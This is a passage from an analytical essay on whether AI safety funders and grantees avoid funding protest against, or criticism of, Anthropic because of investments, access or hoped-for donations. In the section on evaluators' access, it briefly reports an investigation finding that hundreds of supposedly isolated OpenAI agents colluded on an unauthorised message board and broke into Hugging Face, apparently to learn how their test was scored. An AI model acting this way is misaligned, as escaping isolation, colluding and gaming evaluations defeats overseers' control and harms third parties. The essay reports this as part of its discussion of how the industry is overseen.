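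The gifts also suggest that any reluctance to fund protest lies more with Coefficient's staff than with Moskovitz. His money has reached PauseAI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund but apparently not through Coefficient. If he objected to protest on principle, he would have blocked both routes. Coefficient's staff might think less of PauseAI than the fund's recommenders do, or they might have closer friends at Anthropic. They might also be happy to leave protest to the fund now that Moskovitz gives through it. This last explanation is the most innocent, but it cannot account for the years before 2026, when he was not yet a donor there.

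Coefficient has shown little sign of moving towards grassroots work. The field-building programme that UC Santa Cruz advertised has a media and communication category, but this is for "thoughtful evidence-based discussion" with a specific educational goal, a description that fits a march poorly. In the summer of 2026, Manifund noted that Coefficient was hiring in Washington for jobs in American AI policy, a move towards conventional politics rather than protest.

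### The trouble with counting funders

Investors in Anthropic gave about 84% of the money in the table, counting only gifts with published amounts. Their true share is lower, because the Future of Life Institute has not said how much it gave PauseAI, and PauseAI US must have raised several hundred thousand dollars more from donors whose gifts are not public. Even so, some of the people who fund protest against Anthropic have a stake in the company.

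The same table made in the summer of 2026, before the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its grants, would have looked like good evidence for Elmore's theory. The only published institutional grants to either group had come from the Future of Life Institute, and the funders with well-known stakes in Anthropic had contributed nothing except some advances. Since a single round of grants reversed this pattern, the record of who funded these groups is not strong evidence for either side.

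The table also has fewer independent cases than rows. Tallinn's money supported the Long-Term Future Fund, including $692,000 in the second half of 2023, and he and the Future of Life Institute jointly paid for a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that year. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026, could become another source of money for protest, but hardly an independent one. It uses the same method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and began with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Manifund expected it to give away $20 million in 2026.

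Worse, the table has no large funder without ties to serve as a comparison. The Future of Life Institute comes closest because its fortune began with Buterin's gift, but Tallinn helped to found it, and by his account it has also invested in AI. The only donors likely to be free of ties are individuals. PauseAI UK raised about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and its own community. This shows that such donors exist, but they are no substitute for an institution with millions to spend.

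The beliefs funders held before anyone asked them for money predict who paid for protest better than their shareholdings do. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits and off-switches, and the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause before either PauseAI group existed. Open Philanthropy had chosen to work with the industry. But a funder's friends and investments may have helped shape its beliefs.

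The refusals also do not seem to reflect a ban on a whole kind of work. An individual donor who shortlisted PauseAI US in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) wrote that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly blacklisted any strategy for reducing extinction risk. He therefore treated its support for a group as only weak to moderate evidence of the group's quality. But staff can avoid a kind of work for years without a rule against it, so the lack of a blacklist is only mildly reassuring.

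### Who pays for protests at the companies' offices

No funder appears to have announced a grant for a particular protest at Anthropic or OpenAI. The published grants are for general support or public awareness, so outsiders cannot trace them to a specific protest. But PauseAI US said in 2024 that it sometimes protested at the offices of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had a demonstration planned for that November. Anyone who has since given it unrestricted money has helped pay for such events, even if the grant description doesn't mention them.

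The Future of Life Institute is the clearest example of an institution funding groups that protest at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given money to PauseAI before the London march of February 2026, which started at OpenAI's offices, and it then backed PauseAI US, whose home area includes Anthropic's headquarters. Tallinn's money had reached PauseAI US as advances by late 2024, and he and Moskovitz both supported PauseAI after the march. Because both groups ask every company to stop, these payments do not show whether either man would fund a campaign aimed only at Anthropic.

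Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $626,000 in general support for the Future of Life Institute between 2017 and 2020, before the institute called for a pause. The institute had little need for more money after Buterin's gift in 2021, so the lack of later grants is weak evidence of disapproval.

### Farm animals

Coefficient supports groups that press food companies to treat farm animals better, and Open Philanthropy (2025) reported on several of them in its November newsletter. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition against cages for hens, found that companies had fulfilled 92% of their cage-free egg pledges with 2024 deadlines. L214, a French group best known for undercover films of slaughterhouses, won a commitment likely to cover more than 200 million chickens a year. Open Philanthropy also announced a grant to OBRAZ, a Czech group, to secure similar commitments from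 companies there.

The newsletter does not mention how these groups put pressure on companies, but their methods have included street protest. L214's volunteers hold demonstrations outside supermarkets, much like the small cage-free protests that Karnofsky praised. Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, gave a TED talk on how to end factory farming. Open Philanthropy was thus willing to fund confrontation with an industry that one of its directors publicly wanted to end.

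This record makes a general distaste for protest unlikely. It also somewhat weakens the theory about Moskovitz's reputation, though a donor might reasonably expect less trouble from a protest about hens than from one against the technology industry, where he made his fortune.

The best explanation that doesn't involve a conflict of interest is the difference in results. A programme officer can count cage-free pledges, check whether companies keep them and estimate how many hens each dollar helps. Open Philanthropy commissioned a case study of how the corporate campaigns developed and what they achieved. PauseAI can count emails to politicians and people at a march, but nobody knows how many emails or marchers it takes to make a treaty more likely. PauseAI's demand would also cost a company far more than a cage-free pledge.

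The staff also differ in experience. Bollard's team has spent years working with campaigners, whereas Green-Lowe found hardly anyone with a background in political advocacy among the people who make AI safety grants. Someone who has watched ten protesters change a company's policy will find it easier to imagine this happening again. But there is no sign that Open Philanthropy's leaders had ties to the egg industry through marriage or board seats, so the theory about ties to Anthropic also predicts the different treatment of hen and AI campaigns.

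The argument from measurable wins is stronger for 2026 than for 2023. When Open Philanthropy began supporting cage-free campaigns, nobody could know that companies would keep 92% of the pledges due by 2024. It took a chance on a promising tactic and measured the results later. Elmore asked for $85,000 on Manifund in 2023, so a similar trial of AI protest would have cost Open Philanthropy less than a third of the average grant in Coefficient's field-building programme.

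## Whether funders and grantees hold back criticism of the companies

Only a few funders have had to decide whether to pay for a protest at an AI company, but hundreds of people who live on AI safety grants talk about Anthropic and OpenAI in public. If wanting to keep access to the companies influences the field, it should affect what these people say and leave out. Speaking publicly costs almost nothing, so a lack of money cannot explain why someone stays silent.

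Whether a funder criticizes a company can also help show if it is protecting its access to the company or its donor's investments. Open Philanthropy received no shares in OpenAI for its $30 million grant, so if it held back criticism of OpenAI, a hope of influencing the company would explain this better than concern for its donor's investments.

### Muehlhauser's list

In his corrections of November 2024, Muehlhauser called the frontier companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies "in their official communications", and that many senior employees of grantees did too, but that such criticism was too rare. Some readers doubted that it was common, so at least a month later he posted a list of examples. A colleague had gathered them as a "convenience sample"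 of whatever was easy to find.

Of the list's 32 links, 29 lead to posts on X by 18 people, some of whom worked at Open Philanthropy. The other three lead to an essay, an open letter asking for protection for AI company employees who warn the public, and the Future of Life Institute's 2024 safety index, for which several grantees graded the companies.

A reader asked whether Kelsey Piper, who wrote for the Future Perfect section of the news site Vox, was a grantee. The colleague checked again, and Muehlhauser removed Piper and another Future Perfect journalist, Sigal Samuel, from the list because Open Philanthropy had not funded the section. The reader also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Muehlhauser kept him on the list because Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and might do so again. That leaves 27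 posts by 16 people, including six by Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI.

The list shows that some people who depend on Open Philanthropy do criticise AI companies. It can't show how often grantees do so, because the colleague was looking for criticism and had no reason to record who stayed silent. It is also weak evidence for Muehlhauser's original claim about official communications, since nearly everything on it is a personal post.

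The ID number of a post on X encodes when it was published, and 21 of the 27 posts date from two short periods in 2024. Thirteen are from 17 May to 6 June, when OpenAI's leading safety researchers had just resigned and Piper had revealed that the company made departing staff sign agreements not to disparage it. Eight are from 25 September to 1 October, just after news broke that OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Most of the posts were therefore probably about OpenAI. If so, the list cannot show that grantees felt free to criticise Anthropic.

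At least one item on the list, an essay by Stephen Casper, is plainly about Anthropic. Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote sceptically about the company's research into what happens inside its models. The safety index also covered Anthropic and gave it a C, the best grade of the six companies. Both are measured criticism that Anthropic could easily tolerate.

### OpenAI after the board crisis

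In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, including Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Habryka wrote in 2024 that the affair had ended Open Philanthropy's good relations with OpenAI. He thought the funder was now fairly relaxed about grantees who criticised the company because it had no goodwill left to protect.

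He thought criticising Anthropic was still "slightly risky". A grantee could safely mix praise with criticism, but telling the company that it was harming the world or should stop would look like poor judgment. He didn't want to exaggerate this, and said that the funder had been much more anxious about such criticism in the past and that its caution did more damage elsewhere. He also warned that he was speculating about behaviour people have reasons to disguise.

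If Habryka is right, access to the companies explains the pattern better than owning shares in them does, because Open Philanthropy had no obvious financial reason to protect OpenAI before the crisis. His account is also compatible with Muehlhauser's list, which contains plenty of criticism of OpenAI and some measured criticism of Anthropic, but no obvious demand that Anthropic stop.

But OpenAI gave people much more to criticise in 2024 than it had before, so grantees might have criticised it more even if Open Philanthropy's attitude had never changed. Former employees of AI companies, who don't usually depend on Coefficient for money, also went easier on Anthropic. Until recently, according to Fortune (2026), researchers who resigned with public warnings had mostly aimed them at OpenAI. That changed somewhat in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor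 OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Former employees' earlier silence about Anthropic suggests that the company had behaved better, or had kept its staff's loyalty.

Open Philanthropy has also helped with public warnings about AI that blamed no one in particular. One of its employees recalled that colleagues were excited about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and spent time finding more people to sign it. Executives of the frontier companies also signed the statement, so supporting it did not put any relationship at risk.

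The same employee said that people who have not applied for funding also ask staff about their plans, and staff tell them if a plan seems counterproductive. A critic of Open Philanthropy had complained about this "checking-in", and said that people around the funder were much quicker to criticize action than inaction. Each conversation may be sensible and honest, but if staff think well of Anthropic, many plans to criticize the company could be dropped at this stage without a refusal, a threat or a written record.

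### What Moskovitz said about Anthropic

Moskovitz has become one of Anthropic's more prominent critics. On 19 November 2026, the day of the listing, the *New York Times* published an article about his unease. Jacobine (2026) reposted part of it as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had already expressed similar worries in several social media posts.

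According to the article, he had also been a board observer at Anthropic, which let him attend board meetings but not vote. While he held that position, he had access that he might have lost by quarreling publicly with the company. He transferred his shares to a nonprofit in early 2025, the article reports, a year before his gift to MIRI. By the time he paid for campaigns to halt AI development, he no longer stood to lose money personally if Anthropic's price fell. His spokesman, Mike Levine, would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares or what the proceeds will pay for.

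A grantee who stays quiet for fear of offending Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, now has much less reason to worry, at least about saying that Anthropic is moving too fast. His own criticism is the best evidence against the idea that restraint comes from the top. It is weaker evidence about how free grantees are to speak, because nobody can cut off his funding. He also criticized Anthropic along with the other frontier companies and did not accuse it of dishonesty, so a grantee with harsher criticism would still have to guess how he, or the staff who recommend grants, would take it.

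### Hendrycks and the statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

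The centre's supporting charges were more specific. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the centre accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, of dropping its promises of a unilateral pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Karnofsky led that revision. The centre's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), describes it as joining a coalition, while the newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the centre led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

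Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, then said that many AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but had not signed because they feared for their relationships or future funding. He did not name the groups or describe any threat.

No safety group appears to have confirmed this about itself, but a group that was afraid to sign would be unlikely to say why. Neither Coefficient nor Anthropic appears to have answered him. An Anthropic spokesperson had responded to similar criticism from Coxon in September by pointing to the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

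The list of signatories is at least consistent with what Hendrycks said. The roughly 90 names displayed on the statement's website include leaders of PauseAI, PauseAI US, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group ControlAI, but nobody from METR, Redwood Research, MATS or BlueDot Impact. Staff from those four groups may be among the 900 or so signatories the site doesn't display. Redwood, MATS and BlueDot have received some of Coefficient's largest recent grants. The heads of PauseAI, MIRI and a group called Evitable all signed, and they had little to lose by it. In March 2026, Transformer had named their three groups as unlikely to get much money from Anthropic's staff.

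However, these groups are unlikely to get Anthropic's money because they have opposed the company for years, and that opposition would have led them to sign regardless of donors. Redwood and MATS, whose people often work with the companies or go on to join them, might have declined for equally sincere reasons.

Some groups signed despite having money at stake. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million early in 2026, and its president, Nate Soares, signed. The next day, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares called the company's communications "slimy". He argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence because circumstances seem to force them to has an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances. Fournes signed for PauseAI months after Tallinn and Moskovitz had become its largest known backers. Casper also signed, as did Mark Nitzberg, who directs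 a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy helped start with a grant of more than $5 million. None of them can have thought that criticising Anthropic would ruin them. MIRI and PauseAI are special cases, though, because their donors knew what they were funding and other supporters might have left if the groups had kept quiet.

A group could also have had good reasons unrelated to money for not signing. It might think that Anthropic falls short but is still the best of the frontier companies. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes roughly this view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks the company can be both the best of the alternatives and "insufficient to meet the moment". He also criticized Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill, which he thought might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Someone with his opinions could agree with much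 of the statement and still refuse to endorse its unqualified conclusion.

Others might worry that criticizing Anthropic would help less careful companies. One writer on AI safety decided that he had been too hard on Anthropic, because it had a better safety culture than OpenAI and was willing to make sacrifices to show that it cared. He now tells people he can't talk out of making AI more capable to do so at Anthropic. A group that thinks like him would not want to damage Anthropic's reputation just before its listing unless the statement also named OpenAI, Google and xAI.

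The other signatories were another deterrent. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed the statement, and so did Émile Torres, a philosopher who has spent years attacking effective altruism. Hendrycks was proud of this range. He said that people who disagree about almost everything could all see how dangerous it was for a company to mistake its own dominance for "the greater good". But that range alone might have kept a small policy group with a cautious board from signing.

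Hendrycks also has ties to AI companies. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a direct competitor of Anthropic, for a salary of one dollar and no shares. He later took a similar role at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who has since left to start another company, also signed the statement. By the definition that applies to Open Philanthropy, Hendrycks had a conflict of interest when he organised a statement attacking Anthropic but not its rivals. He had little to gain financially, and according to the preamble, the statement targets Anthropic because all these companies are racing but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Still, anyone who distrusts Karnofsky's judgment because of his relationships has reason to distrust Hendrycks's a little too.

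His claim is therefore second-hand, and he has a stake in the argument. It is believable, because he must have asked many groups to sign and heard their reasons for refusing. But the reasons they gave him are weak evidence of their motives, since people who think a statement is overwrought may find it easier to tell its author that they are worried about funding than to say so.

He also did not say whose money the groups feared losing. If it was Coefficient's, his claim supports Elmore's suspicions about the funder. If it was donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees, that is a different problem, which barely existed when Open Philanthropy turned her down.

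### Why evaluators need access

Organisations that test the companies' models have the strongest honest reason to avoid signing. Outsiders can question a released model and study its answers, but evaluators need the company's cooperation to find out what the model would do without its safeguards, what it wrote in its private reasoning, or what thousands of copies did inside the company's own systems.

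The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents depended on access to OpenAI's records. Hugging Face could have seen that somebody was breaking in, but only those records showed why. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and two METR researchers worked on the investigation inside OpenAI. METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

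OpenAI chose which investigators to let in, but neither METR nor Redwood had to flatter it to be invited, and Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is an outspoken critic of the industry. In this case, access did not stop the investigators from publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and it let them find more damaging facts than a protester outside the building could have. A funder that had to choose between funding such investigations and funding a march could reasonably prefer the investigations.

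But evaluators may still be careful about their tone. A company can tolerate harsh findings about a particular incident from evaluators it considers fair. It would have less reason to invite an evaluator that had publicly declared it unsafe, and readers would have less reason to trust the results. A judge who joined a demonstration against a defendant would have the same problem, even if she was right about him. An honest evaluator with no money worries would therefore probably have stayed off the list of signatories, as METR did.

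An evaluator has to stay neutral in public because its reports depend on that neutrality. Coefficient is a funder and does not test models, so it could pay for both evaluators and critics. Its reason for holding back would have to be that companies might punish Redwood for what other grantees say. OpenAI's invitation to Redwood is weak evidence against that possibility, since Coefficient also funds people who criticise OpenAI.

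Two evaluators, METR and the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, tried for a time to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. In the centre's case, Habryka attributed this to a conflict of interest involving Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff.

Their caution could make it harder for other groups to stay independent of Open Philanthropy. Habryka pointed out that a very large share of the money from other donors then went to these two organisations. That money was scarce, so less was left for everyone else who could not or would not take Open Philanthropy's money, which would include a protest group it had turned away.

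A grantee that avoids one funder can still have ties to AI companies through another. METR received money from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, and Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic. METR's rule on donations does not exclude a shareholder who has no role at the company. This rule is defensible, because METR would have trouble paying its staff if it also refused every donor who had invested in AI.

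### The gifts that people expect

All this could soon matter much more, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a stake worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Transformer had estimated the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, so the sum had roughly tripled in eight months. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* adds that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. Many employees have also promised to give, though nobody knows how much.

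Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health, but even a small part would transform the field. If the founders gave away 5% of the pledged amount each year ($5.6 billion) and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $280 million a year from them, eight times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025.

A hope of this size can keep a group quiet even if no donor ever asks it to be. Imagine a research group with a budget of $2 million a year. Its director agrees with every word of a statement against Anthropic. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's staff will give her group $5 million over the next few years, and guesses that signing would cut the chance to 10%. Signing would then cost the group $500,000 in expected donations, a quarter of its annual budget, and would add one more name to a list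 of a thousand. She might well decide that the group will do more good by staying off the list. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

Nobody has threatened her in this example, and she has not acted badly. She may be wrong about the donors, who might have admired her for signing, but she has no safe way to find out. If the chance of a gift had been 2%, and signing had halved it, her expected loss would have been only $50,000 and she might have signed. The richer Anthropic's staff become, the more money a group can expect to lose by criticizing the company, even if the staff's attitudes don't change. When cautious groups don't sign, those that do look more extreme, which makes other cautious groups warier of signing.

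Karnofsky has noticed a version of this problem with outside reviews of the companies' safety claims. Anthropic's revised scaling policy recommends such reviews and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, he wrote that many of the company's employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no shares could still hope for donations from people who do.

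Few organisations were prepared for donations from AI company employees in the spring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from frontier AI companies and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these employees. This means the group that organised the statement against Anthropic had not publicly ruled out taking money from Anthropic's employees.

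Some donors may be more willing to fund critics than grantees fear. Many of Anthropic's employees are alarmed about AI, and people who join a company because they worry about catastrophe may want outsiders to scrutinize it. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would welcome employees using their money to improve their own industry. But he doubted that they could resist competitive pressure unless something held the whole industry to account.

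Coefficient could be one of the main channels for this wealth. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW points out that this is close to a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She counted about $370 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and employees, and assumed they would give away a tenth of it each year. The annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster, but it would shrink just as quickly if AI shares fell.

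Berger replied that Coefficient is not "the Anthropic Foundation." That is true of the money it has given away so far, but a grantee deciding whether to sign a statement in 2026 is thinking about where the next grant will come from. Coefficient openly invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. If a large share of them turn out to work at Anthropic, a group that offends those donors might lose its funding even if Coefficient's own staff admire it for speaking out.

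Coefficient could reduce this fear fairly cheaply. It could fund groups that criticize AI companies several years in advance, combine donations so that no group depends on a single donor, and promise in writing that such criticism will never count against an applicant. The promise would help least where Habryka sees the risk, because a grantmaker who dislikes an attack on Anthropic can always call it poor judgment.
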